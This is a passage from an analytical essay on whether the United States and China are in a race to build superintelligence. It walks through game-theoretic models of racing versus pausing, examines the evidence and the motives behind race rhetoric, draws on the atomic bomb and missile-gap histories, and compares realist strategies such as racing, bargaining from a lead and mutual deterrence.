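If a catastrophe would be as bad as victory would be good, the crossover is at a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe, close to Ash's figure. It falls to 10 per cent if a catastrophe would be nine times as bad, and to 1 per cent if it would be 99 times as bad. The crossover doesn't depend on how bad losing the race would be, because nobody loses when both hold back. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman also describe the race as a stag hunt, on strategic grounds.

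One reader of the essay objected that victory might be as good as catastrophe would be bad. A leader who expected superintelligence to cure ageing, for example, might see the choice as one between dying and living more or less for ever. That would push the crossover back towards 50 per cent. And if the gain from winning is larger than the loss from losing, there is a range of very low risks in which both sides would rather race than have nobody build. The last step of the common argument, that both sides would prefer mutual restraint, fails in that range.

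RAND researchers published a similar analysis, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model exactly one of two countries will develop AGI, and each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Restraint here means building more carefully, and nobody has the option of not building. The first country to finish gets *A* and the second gets *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance *x* of finishing first, which is less than one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

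(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*,

and a stag hunt if the cost is greater than the figure on the left.

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2. Accelerating against a careful rival then raises a country's expected gain by 0.3 × 80 = 24, not counting the danger.

| One country's payoff | Cost of danger 10 | Cost of danger 40 |
|---|---|---|
| It alone accelerates (*T*) | 74 | 44 |
| Neither accelerates (*R*) | 60 | 60 |
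| Both accelerate (*P*) | 50 | 20 |
| Only the rival accelerates (*S*) | 26 | −4 |

If the harm from a race is set at 10, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If it is set at 40, each prefers the baseline if the other keeps to it, but still accelerates if the other does. Each would respond to acceleration in the same way even if the harm were set at a million, because both countries suffer the full harm as soon as either accelerates. The model makes the questionable assumption that a country joining a race already under way adds nothing to the danger. Abraham and colleagues accept that the game would change if a second racer made catastrophe more likely.

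### Does it help to play more than once?

Players in a prisoner's dilemma can sometimes cooperate if they meet repeatedly, because each can punish the other later. The AI race is an awkward case because it ends when somebody succeeds. Abraham and colleagues therefore suppose that in each round AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*, and that both countries earn something in the meantime from ordinary AI. Let *h* be how much more a country earns per round by keeping to the baseline alongside its rival than by accelerating alone. If each country has to pick one policy and stick to it, mutual restraint is stable when

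*h* > ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*].

With the numbers above and a cost of 10, the part in square brackets is 14. *h* then has to exceed about 1.6 if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, and 14 if the chance is 50 per cent. So restraint is easier to keep up while AGI seems far away, which is also when governments are least likely to think they need an agreement. *h* may not even be positive, since a country that accelerated would normally have better AI to sell and use in the meantime.

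Countries can also respond to each other as they go. Under a "grim trigger" strategy, both keep to the baseline until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. If AGI is probably many rounds away, the threat works as long as both countries are better off each round when both are careful than when both accelerate. This is a weaker condition, but the strategy requires each country to notice when the other accelerates.

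Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the rivalry between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma in which each ends up sabotaging the other, although mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth. He finds that repeating the game, which can help players cooperate, instead makes the rivalry worse, as do "wonder weapons" and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. Conditions for cooperation could appear only when he adds existential and systemic risks that build up over time.

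### A worked example

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states competing to build superintelligence. Each state either races or pauses temporarily to make its project as safe as possible, and the danger depends on which kind of state wins. A state that pauses may still finish first, and if it does, there is no danger. If a racing state wins, it keeps control with probability *s*, set at 0.85, which leaves a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe for both states.

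A safe win is worth 1. Losing to a rival who keeps control is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* now stands for the winner's advantage on a scale from 0 to 1. Loss of control is worth −*C*. Take two equally capable states and set *W* to 1, so that the loser gets nothing. Each wins half the time if both race or both pause. A state that races against a pausing equal wins with probability

1/(1 + e^(−(1 − *s*)/*σ*)),

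where *σ* measures how unpredictable the contest is. With *σ* at 0.1, this comes to about 82 per cent.

Suppose the rival pauses. If our state pauses too, it has a 50 per cent chance of a safe win and no risk of catastrophe. If it races, it has an 82 per cent chance of winning, and an 85 per cent chance of keeping control if it wins. Its chance of a safe win is then 69.7 per cent, and its chance of winning but losing control is 12.3 per cent. Racing therefore adds 19.7 percentage points to the chance of a safe win and 12.3 points to the chance of catastrophe, so it is the better choice only if *C* is less than 19.7/12.3, or about 1.6.

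Now suppose the rival races. If our state races too, it has a 42.5 per cent chance of a safe win, and the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent. If it pauses, its chance of a safe win drops to 18.2 per cent, while the chance of catastrophe falls only to 12.3 per cent, because the rival will probably win anyway. Pausing therefore lowers the chance of a safe win by 24.26 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by 2.74, so it is worth doing only if *C* is above about 8.9.

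| One state's payoff | *C* = 1 | *C* = 5 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races, the rival pauses (*T*) | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| Both pause (*R*) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both race (*P*) | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |
| It pauses, the rival races (*S*) | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| **Stable outcomes** | Both race | Both race, or both pause | Both pause |

The first column is a prisoner's dilemma and the second is a stag hunt. In the third, each state is better off pausing even if the other state races, a case that never occurs in the RAND model.

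For equal rivals in general, racing is the only stable outcome when *C* is below

*W*(1 − e^(−*b*))/(2(1 − *s*)) − 1, where *b* = (1 − *s*)/*σ*,

and pausing is the only one when *C* is above

*sW*(e^*b* − 1)/(2(1 − *s*)) − 1.

A state that finds second place acceptable has less reason to take risks. If *W* is 0.7, so that a safe loser still gets 0.3, the two thresholds fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9.

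More uncertainty also favours a pause. Doubling *σ* to 0.2, with *W* back at 1, lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then adds less to a state's chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues describe *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all. But in their equations one of the two states always wins, so *σ* measures how often the slower state wins by luck. We therefore cannot infer from their result how states would behave if they thought superintelligence might never arrive.

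### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

Rivals are rarely equal. Suppose one state leads by 0.2, on a scale where racing adds 0.15. With *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1 again, the leader wins 88 per cent of the time if both race or both pause, and still wins 62 per cent if it pauses while the laggard races.

If the laggard races, pausing reduces the leader's chance of a safe win from 75 to 62 per cent, but it also cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15 per cent to less than 6. The leader will therefore pause if *C* is above about 1.4. If the leader pauses, racing increases the laggard's chance of a safe win from 12 to 32 per cent, but creates the same risk of catastrophe of nearly 6 per cent. The laggard will therefore race if *C* is below about 3.6. For any *C* between 1.4 and 3.6, the only stable outcome is that the leader pauses and the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call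 "Subversion".

This result is uncomfortable for anyone who hopes a leader can set an example, because the leader's sensible restraint gives the laggard an opening. Once the cost exceeds 3.6, however, both pause without needing to trust each other, whereas equal rivals need trust until the cost reaches 8.9. The leader could also make the laggard less desperate by promising it a share of the gains. If *W* is 0.7, the laggard stops racing at a cost of about 2.2 instead of 3.6.

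### A catastrophe that deters nobody

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on whether rivals race. Suppose, for example, that a government is certain its rival will deploy AGI if it does not, and that the chance *q* of a catastrophe of size *D* is the same either way. If the government deploys first, its expected payoff is the prize minus *qD*. If it waits, its expected payoff is −*qD*. Deploying first is therefore better by the value of the prize, however large *D* is.

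Tan calls this the cancellation effect. His "suicide region" is the set of conditions in which rational players deploy despite expecting a net loss. The region widens as *D* grows, because a larger *D* worsens the outcome without changing the players' behaviour. He also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race, since they leave the prize intact.

In reply to the RAND paper, he says that it describes governments that have not yet decided whether to race, while he describes a race in which each player already assumes the other will accelerate. The two accounts differ less than this suggests, because the cost *c* also cancels in the RAND model when the rival is sure to accelerate. The remaining disagreement is over whether a government can still make its own restraint depend on its rival's, which the mathematics cannot settle.

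The cancellation also depends on the second racer adding no danger. In the example from Roussel and colleagues, pausing while a rival races lowers the chance of catastrophe by 2.74 percentage points, so a high enough *C* outweighs the prize. Because this reduction is small, Tan's conclusion is close to right for leaders who fear catastrophe only moderately, if the rival is going to race.

Tan proposes making unsafe deployment more expensive through private liability, or making victory less valuable by sharing the prize. In his two-player model, liability would have to reach 2*D* because each player ignores the harm to the other. Liability might at least deter firms, but under anarchy nobody could collect it from a great power. Sharing the prize has the same effect as reducing *W*. States could at least agree to that, though each would have to believe that the winner would share it.

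### How far can the models be trusted?

All these results depend on what leaders believe about the danger, rightly or wrongly. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risks and rewards in the same way. If they don't, one sceptical government is enough to start a race. Suppose both governments think a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as victory would be good, but one puts the probability of catastrophe at 30 per cent and the other at 1 per cent. In the LessWrong model, the sceptical government will build whatever the other does, and the worried one builds too because it knows this.

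The 15 per cent risk that Roussel and colleagues use comes from surveys in which AI researchers estimated how likely advanced AI is to turn out very badly. The surveys did not cover how much safer a pause would make it. The thresholds in the paper's worked example depend heavily on its assumption that a pausing state runs no risk. If a pausing state still ran a 10 per cent risk, and racing gave the same advantage in speed, the thresholds would rise from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 6 and 29.

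Two of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. Anyone can check the equations, so the affiliation is a reason to scrutinize the choice of numbers and the paper's suggestion that a moratorium may be closer than people think.

The models also treat each state as a single person with settled preferences. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American president's party has to think about elections every four years, which may favour choices that are bad for the country in the long run. In the RAND model, governments direct their firms' research, and a government that could not do so might sign an agreement it was unable to keep.

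Each model also has a single winner. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the race ends when one state succeeds, but in practice the loser might carry on and later lose control of its own system. This could strengthen the case for a joint pause, since even a safe victory would not end the danger, but weaken the case for pausing alone. The winner's advantage would also shrink if others could easily copy it, and RAND's researchers accept that coming second might even be better.

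The equations leave out verification too, though a stag hunt depends on each side's confidence in the other. A player should cooperate only if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is greater than

(*P* − *S*)/((*P* − *S*) + (*R* − *T*)).

In the worked example with *C* at 5, this comes to about 20 per cent, so even a fairly suspicious government should pause. With *C* at 2, it is 79 per cent, and it approaches 100 per cent as *C* falls towards 1.6. Leaders who are only just worried enough to prefer a joint pause would therefore need very good evidence that the other side had no hidden project. Abraham and colleagues say that cooperation will need robust ways to check compliance, but they do not model the cost of these checks or how often they would fail.

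## Are the United States and China racing, and who gains from saying so?

In models of an AI race, two governments are both trying to win. Whether the United States and China are doing so is a question of fact, and people who disagree about it often have different contests in mind. Firms in both countries compete to sell AI and get it adopted. The two countries' militaries compete to use it in war. There may also be a contest to build superintelligence first. Only the superintelligence contest could justify risking everyone's safety, and proof of the other two would not show that it exists.

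### Customers and chips

The Trump administration called its AI Action Plan of July 2025 "Winning the Race", and the plan states that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025). Some officials were thinking of market share. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's" (reported in Yi-Ling Liu, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Transformer). The stack includes chips, data storage and AI models, and Phenomenal World (2025) describes exporting it as the administration's new priority.

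In 2017, China's State Council announced that the country should become a world leader in AI by 2030. China's current plan, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through industry, mainly to boost the economy and cope with demographic change. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, also finds that Chinese policy is broadening from developing AI to spreading it. Amadori and colleagues add that the government has announced it will invest 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) in AI and robotics.

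Both governments want their firms to win customers, but this contest has no obvious finish line. A firm can win back a customer it lost last year, and both countries can grow richer by using AI. According to *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* in *Foreign Affairs*, neither governments nor companies have a clear idea of what winning would look like.

Chip export controls are better evidence that American officials have feared something worse than lost sales. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo traces how a general worry about the misuse of AI became a worry that China might reach AGI first and use it for strategic advantage.

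The Trump administration continued to speak of a race but relaxed export controls on chips. By September 2025 it was planning to let Nvidia and AMD sell chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). It has since allowed exports of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently been racing. They have a point, because a government that expected the first superintelligence to rule the world would be unlikely to sell its rival the means to build one.

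Other American politicians want tighter controls. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) reports that in May 2026 lawmakers proposed the MATCH Act, which would require allies to follow Washington's restrictions. China has responded by trying to do without foreign suppliers. Since late 2025 its chipmakers have had to use at least 50 per cent domestic equipment when they add capacity. In a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen, former engineers of the Dutch firm ASML have built a copy of its most advanced chipmaking machine, though in June 2026 it was unclear whether the copy fully worked. Some call this "China's Manhattan project", but the name is misleading here because the project would produce chipmaking machines, not superintelligence. The overall pattern does look like a security dilemma, in which controls meant to protect the United States give China more reason to become independent of it.

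### Weapons

Both countries are building military AI. Späth reports that when the United States attacked Iran in February 2026, its planners used the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which ran partly on Anthropic's model Claude, to select more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. In an earlier test, 20 people using Maven had matched the speed and efficiency of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. China has spent the past decade developing what it calls military-civil fusion, which Segal says speeds the flow of technologies such as AI to its army. In *AI Diplomacy in a Divided World*, Kennedy (2025) sees an AI-powered build-up with global consequences and thinks the United States was right to restrict chip exports in response.

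None of this shows that either country has taken more risks with its weapons because it expected the other to do so. The clearest example of such pressure is Ukraine's war with Russia. Ukraine says a person must confirm every drone strike, but Späth expects its forces to drop this requirement before long, because confirmation takes time and is impossible when the enemy jams communications. American and Chinese commanders who expected a war with each other could reason the same way. The public evidence so far shows an arms competition between the two countries, but not whether it has become a race.

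### Superintelligence

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), observed that the idea had so far had little influence on military or industrial policy. Most American politicians wanted to stay ahead of China in technology generally, which does not require a race to superintelligence. Trump's officials have disagreed about whether AGI is close. His adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea that it is imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026.

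In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh disputed the idea of a superintelligence race between the United States and China. He argued that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He does think that American companies are racing, as the title *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* states. If he is right, the main competitors are all under one government, which could make rules for them.

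Liu's article draws on *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. It sets out the Chinese evidence:

- The AI+ Initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence.
- The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence".
- The government has made no concerted move to bring the country's computing power together, which Liu considers necessary for a serious state project.
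- China's top economic planning body compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.
- Several prominent Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, and think it will need a body that can act in the physical world.

Chinese firms state more ambitious AI goals than their government's documents do. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, and Alibaba has stated a roadmap to superintelligence. Alibaba also decided in September 2025 to spend more on AI than the 50 billion dollars it had planned, according to a Bloomberg report that the China scholar Kyle Chan cites in his 2026 testimony to Congress. Another report he cites put big American technology companies' AI investment at about 650 billion dollars for 2026 alone. Despite this gap in spending, Alibaba's roadmap is evidence against any claim that only Americans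 aim at superintelligence. We also can't treat the roadmap as purely private, because CERRE describes Chinese firms as effectively subordinate to the state's objectives.

Späth disagrees with Ó hÉigeartaigh. He believes that the contest between the United States and China is "genuinely first-past-the-post", and that coming second would be a growing strategic loss. His subtitle, "The race that isn't one", means that he sees two contests with different rules rather than a single race. The second contest involves all the other states, which he argues need not build the best models because freely available ones catch up within three to six months. But if followers can catch up that quickly, Späth needs to explain why coming second would be such a loss for a superpower. He does point to scarce researchers, whom nobody can copy, as the most durable advantage.

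### Could China be racing in secret?

The best reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that published plans are poor evidence of what a government intends. A state that hoped to surprise its rivals with superintelligence would not announce the project in a Five-Year Plan. Rendall and colleagues allow for this when they write that China does not seem to be racing "at any rate in public". Even if China's leaders have no such project now, they could start one later. Realists therefore advise governments to plan for what a rival could do.

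There is some historical support for this. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme ever. Beijing also appears to treat AI as a strategic asset. Amadori and colleagues cite reports that Chinese AI leaders have been warned to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear they might give away secrets.

Planning for China's capabilities requires an estimate of them, and the estimate is not especially alarming. Chan told Congress that if everything depended on computing power and a race to AGI, the United States would have the decisive advantage. According to IT Brief New Zealand, a supporter of chip controls quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as complaining that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. A secret Chinese project would face the same chip shortage, though it could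 still succeed if better algorithms made up for it.

The reply also applies from China's side. A cautious official in Beijing can read an American plan called "Winning the Race" and listen to American firms describe the superintelligence they hope to build. By the realists' own rule, that official should prepare for an American bid for dominance. Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* claims that both governments already know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other side getting it. Chinese policy documents offer little support for this claim, but it could become true. Rendall and colleagues warn that talk of a race may push China into one.

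The weight a government should give to suspicions of cheating also depends on the stakes. In a stag hunt, the worse a catastrophe would be, the less a government needs to trust its rival before it should pause. Secrecy is therefore a good reason to want inspections and better intelligence, but whether it is also a reason to race depends on one's view of the danger.

### Who gains from the story?

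American technology firms have long found the threat of China useful. Liu cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and asked for billions of dollars of public money in response. One of the officials later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI warned a congressional subcommittee that China was outspending the United States on AI, and his company won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. Leopold Aschenbrenner published an essay on the coming race in 2024, then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in chips, energy and data centres.

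Firms also use the story of a race with China to argue against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave Americans behind their Chinese competitors. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, found that companies and their allies made similar arguments against a federal data protection law, antitrust reforms and an AI accountability bill. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". The bill would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The following year the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but it never became law. Its supporters also warned of losing to China.

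Companies can draw opposite conclusions from the same race. Nvidia, which loses chip sales because of export controls, argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told an Axios conference that selling the chips to China "is mortgaging our future as a country". Export controls would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. In both cases the policy presented as patriotic suits the company's business, which is a reason to check the argument but does not refute it. Liu accepts that some advocates sincerely believe in the race. Liu's article also discloses that Transformer's main funder is the foundation Coefficient Giving. The foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, funded two of the research organisations that Liu says shaped Biden's policy.

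Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, asks whether deregulation would help a country win an AI race, leaving aside whether there is one. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that it would, and identifies three assumptions behind that belief: that a lead gained by moving faster will last, that regulation slows innovation substantially, and that the extra speed makes the country safer overall.

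Abiri challenges the assumption of a lasting lead by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. This is good evidence that leads have been short. But someone who expects AI to take over AI research could accept the figure and still say that the final lead will last. A narrow gap may also tempt the leader to cut corners. Abiri's argument about the cost of regulation relies heavily on research into environmental rules, which finds that they usually have small effects on competitiveness. AI rules might differ, and some surely cost more than others.

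His case is strongest on safety. If a firm skips tests that would have shown its model could help someone make a biological weapon, the firm's host country is exposed along with everyone else. Politicians who would drop such tests to beat China need to show that the lead is worth more than the added danger, which they can't do just by calling the competition a race.

Officials can also cite the race to justify decisions they have already made. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The same day, the Chinese firm DeepSeek released R1, a model that alarmed many Americans. Sacks then said R1 showed that the president had been right to rescind the order. R1 may have strengthened the case for deregulation, but it cannot have prompted a decision that Trump's team had prepared before its release.

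In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), Edemilson Paraná argues that race language is "not politically neutral". He wrote the article for the Chinese state-run magazine Beijing Review after the September summit at which the United States and China agreed to an AI dialogue. Paraná does not deny that the rivalry is real, but he says that race language helps American firms win investment and light regulation. He also says that each side will speed up if it assumes the other would exploit any restraint.

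This view is close to what Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rendall argue, but Beijing also has an interest in promoting it, since China would benefit if Americans stopped believing in the race and lifted the chip controls. E. H. Carr's suspicion of powers that preach harmony applies here, although he was writing about dominant powers and China is trying to catch up. One Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai gave a less self-serving reason to worry about the rhetoric, saying that the American plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

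### The feared German bomb

Haydn Belfield's essay *Are you really in a race?* describes two earlier occasions when well-informed Americans raced against an opponent who was not racing. In the first, the Hungarian-born physicist Leo Szilard feared that Germany, whose scientists had been first to split the uranium atom, would build an atomic bomb. In August 1939 he persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt. Roosevelt approved a bomb programme in October 1941, and at its peak the Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of American GDP.

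Germany considered a programme on that scale and decided against it in June 1942. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and his physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Other weapons needed the same raw materials and workers. Werner Heisenberg, the leading scientist, could not guarantee that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. German physicists continued small-scale research, but the Allies did not know how little they were doing until late 1944, when investigators captured some of their papers in Strasbourg.

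Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British team at Los Alamos because he thought only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using an atomic bomb. He later said he was shocked in March 1944 to hear General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, say that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When he learned at the end of that year that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, he asked to leave. American security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was going. He is usually described as the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience.

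Rotblat recalled that some of his colleagues stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work, and others because it might save American lives in the war with Japan. Szilard also stayed, but in July 1945 he and about 70 other scientists petitioned the president to restrict the bomb's use against Japan. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki the next month.

The case shows that fear of a rival can start a project which then continues without the rival. It does not show that Szilard was wrong in 1939, since he could not have known what Germany would decide, and a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been a disaster. Belfield suggests that nuclear weapons might have arrived a decade later without the scientists' campaign, but this is a guess, since other governments also had physicists who understood fission. His point about the value of information is better supported.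 If the Allies had known in 1942 what they knew by the end of 1944, the main argument for hurrying would have disappeared.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October. In November, a panel of experts warned President Eisenhower in the Gaither Report that the Soviets were pulling ahead. By the summer of 1958, the US Air Force and CIA estimated that the Soviets would have several hundred of these missiles by 1960 or 1961, perhaps as early as 1959, and thousands later. A force of that size could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground, leaving the United States unable to retaliate.

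Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst at RAND, worked seventy-hour weeks on the problem and did not join the pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect it. In 1961 he saw a new secret estimate that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles, all at one site. The United States had about forty. Nikita Khrushchev had boasted that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages", but he had decided in 1958 not to build a large force. Ellsberg realised that the Soviets had passed up their only chance of a disarming strike, which undermined his belief that they were bent on conquering the world.

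Khrushchev did conceal his intentions, as realists would expect, but he was hiding weakness. A government that always assumes a secretive rival is stronger than it looks will sometimes race against one that is bluffing. The error cost money, and Belfield thinks it also brought large missile forces forward by about five years. In October 1961 an American official humiliated Khrushchev by revealing that Washington knew about this weakness, and Belfield suggests this may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later.

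The missile gap does not show that alarm about a rival is usually false, because Belfield chose his cases for being mistakes. He notes that American analysts had earlier underestimated the Soviets, expecting them to take a decade to build the atomic bomb they tested in 1949. The Soviets also did build up their missiles in the 1960s, so the alarm was wrong about the timing rather than about what they could eventually do. An American who now suspects that China is not racing has to allow that they may be underestimating it. This will be harder to check than the missile gap was, because satellites could photograph missile sites, but a photograph of a data centre will not show what its owners are training inside.

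## What do realists advise: race, deter or hold back?

A government has to choose a policy even if it cannot see what its rival is training. Several writers start from the realist premise that nobody will rescue a state whose rival gains overwhelming power, but they give different advice. Some advise states to try to win the race to superintelligence, some to threaten anyone who tries to win it, and some to agree not to race. They disagree mainly about how decisive an advantage superintelligence would give and what a losing state would do before its rival built it.

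### Winning the race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a much-discussed case for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He calls his outlook "AGI realism", and he opens the chapter with Winston Churchill's remark that "the story of the human race is War." As *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents it, his argument runs roughly as follows:

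1. As the dominance doctrine holds, AI that does AI research will give its owner a decisive military advantage. Vastly superhuman systems will arrive about a year after AGI.
2. China is still in contention, and lax security at American labs would let it steal their work.
3. A Chinese victory might produce a stable totalitarian regime over the whole world.
4. The United States must therefore get there first, with far better security, and solve the hard but probably manageable problem of controlling what it builds.

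James Fearon's defence of nuclear deterrence is an objection to the first step of Aschenbrenner's argument. If Aschenbrenner is right about the military advantage, his argument is weakest at the last step, which assumes that China will keep racing until somebody wins. A government that expected to end up at America's mercy could also try to stop the American project.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's call in November 2024 for a Manhattan-style AGI programme has the same weakness. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe how such a programme might look from Beijing, with the American government gathering chips and top researchers, many of them necessarily Chinese nationals, in a desert compound visible to satellites. They doubt that China would wait to learn whether the Americans had won the race or lost control of their AI.

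Better secrecy would not solve the problem. Soviet spies obtained key information from the original Manhattan Project. *The Manhattan Trap* points out that rivals can keep pace with an American superintelligence project if their spies can get into it, and have more reason to attack it if they can't.

American policy has since adopted the goal of winning, but not Aschenbrenner's proposal that the government take over the leading labs. Ferguson reports that the White House's legislative framework of March 2026 refers to a "national strategy to achieve global AI dominance", but it asks Congress not to create a new AI regulator. In June, President Trump signed an order that asks some companies to submit powerful models for voluntary review 30 days before release. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a post on a personal blog, rates his forecasts about computing and energy above his political ones, and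 notes that he had expected a security response rather than commercial deals and looser export controls.

### Leading in order to bargain

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that a coalition of democracies build a lead in AI and use it to negotiate an end to the race. *The Manhattan Trap* quotes his call for the coalition to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority". The coalition would then offer other countries a share of AI's benefits if they stopped competing with it. Amodei hoped the result might be an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

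The proposal combines a threat with a promised reward, so it does not require Beijing to change its aims, but Beijing must believe that the reward will come. Once the coalition's superiority could not be challenged, only goodwill would make it keep its promises, and a Communist government is unlikely to find the reference to 1991 reassuring. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, observes that promises of reward can lack credibility just as threats can. He thinks they work best when the benefits are continuous and depend on good behaviour. The coalition could begin sharing early, while it still needed something from China, but that would shrink the lead it wanted to use in bargaining.

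Amodei wanted export controls to preserve the lead. After DeepSeek released R1, he argued that if China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have the best models, at least for a time, and they might be able to make that lead last. The Trump administration now lets Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, so it is doubtful that Washington is trying to build the kind of lead Amodei's bargain depends on.

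### Deterring a bid for dominance

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI. They agree with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence could give one state a monopoly on power, and conclude that no rival would allow it. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

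Suppose a state sees its rival approaching superintelligence. The rival might lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate everyone else. Because either outcome threatens the state, it will disable the project before completion. The rival's government can foresee this, so it will not gamble on a project it expects to lose. Hendrycks and colleagues think the superpowers are already in this position and need only recognise it. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades, but think it would give governments a reason to accept inspections in the meantime.

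The standoff depends on several conditions:

- **Detection.** Governments must be able to distinguish a bid for dominance from a data centre that serves consumers. Hendrycks and his co-authors would add inspections to espionage, on the model of the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another.
- **A credible threat.** AI projects must stay vulnerable. The authors want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. They also argue that fortification is impractical, since building deep underground could take three to five times as long and push the cost of a project into the hundreds of billions of dollars.
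- **Known red lines.** Each side must know what the other will not tolerate and how it would respond. Otherwise a government might mistake a limited action against an AI project for the start of a war.
- **Rational opponents.** Governments must keep large stocks of chips away from extremists and reckless regimes, whom the threat might not deter.

The red lines are the hardest condition to meet. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI developers improve their systems in small steps. Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguish research in which AI assists people from fully autonomous AI research, which they consider especially dangerous. A lab could move gradually from one to the other, and an outsider would struggle to say when it had crossed the line. Mueller adds that an explicit red line makes a threat more credible but also shows the opponent how far it can safely go. Leaders dislike committing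 themselves so rigidly, and over the past decade American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out such threats.

Detection is difficult because inspections could expose military and commercial secrets, a problem Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe describe. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could examine a facility and report only whether it was complying. They call this idea speculative, and both governments would have to trust the inspecting AI.

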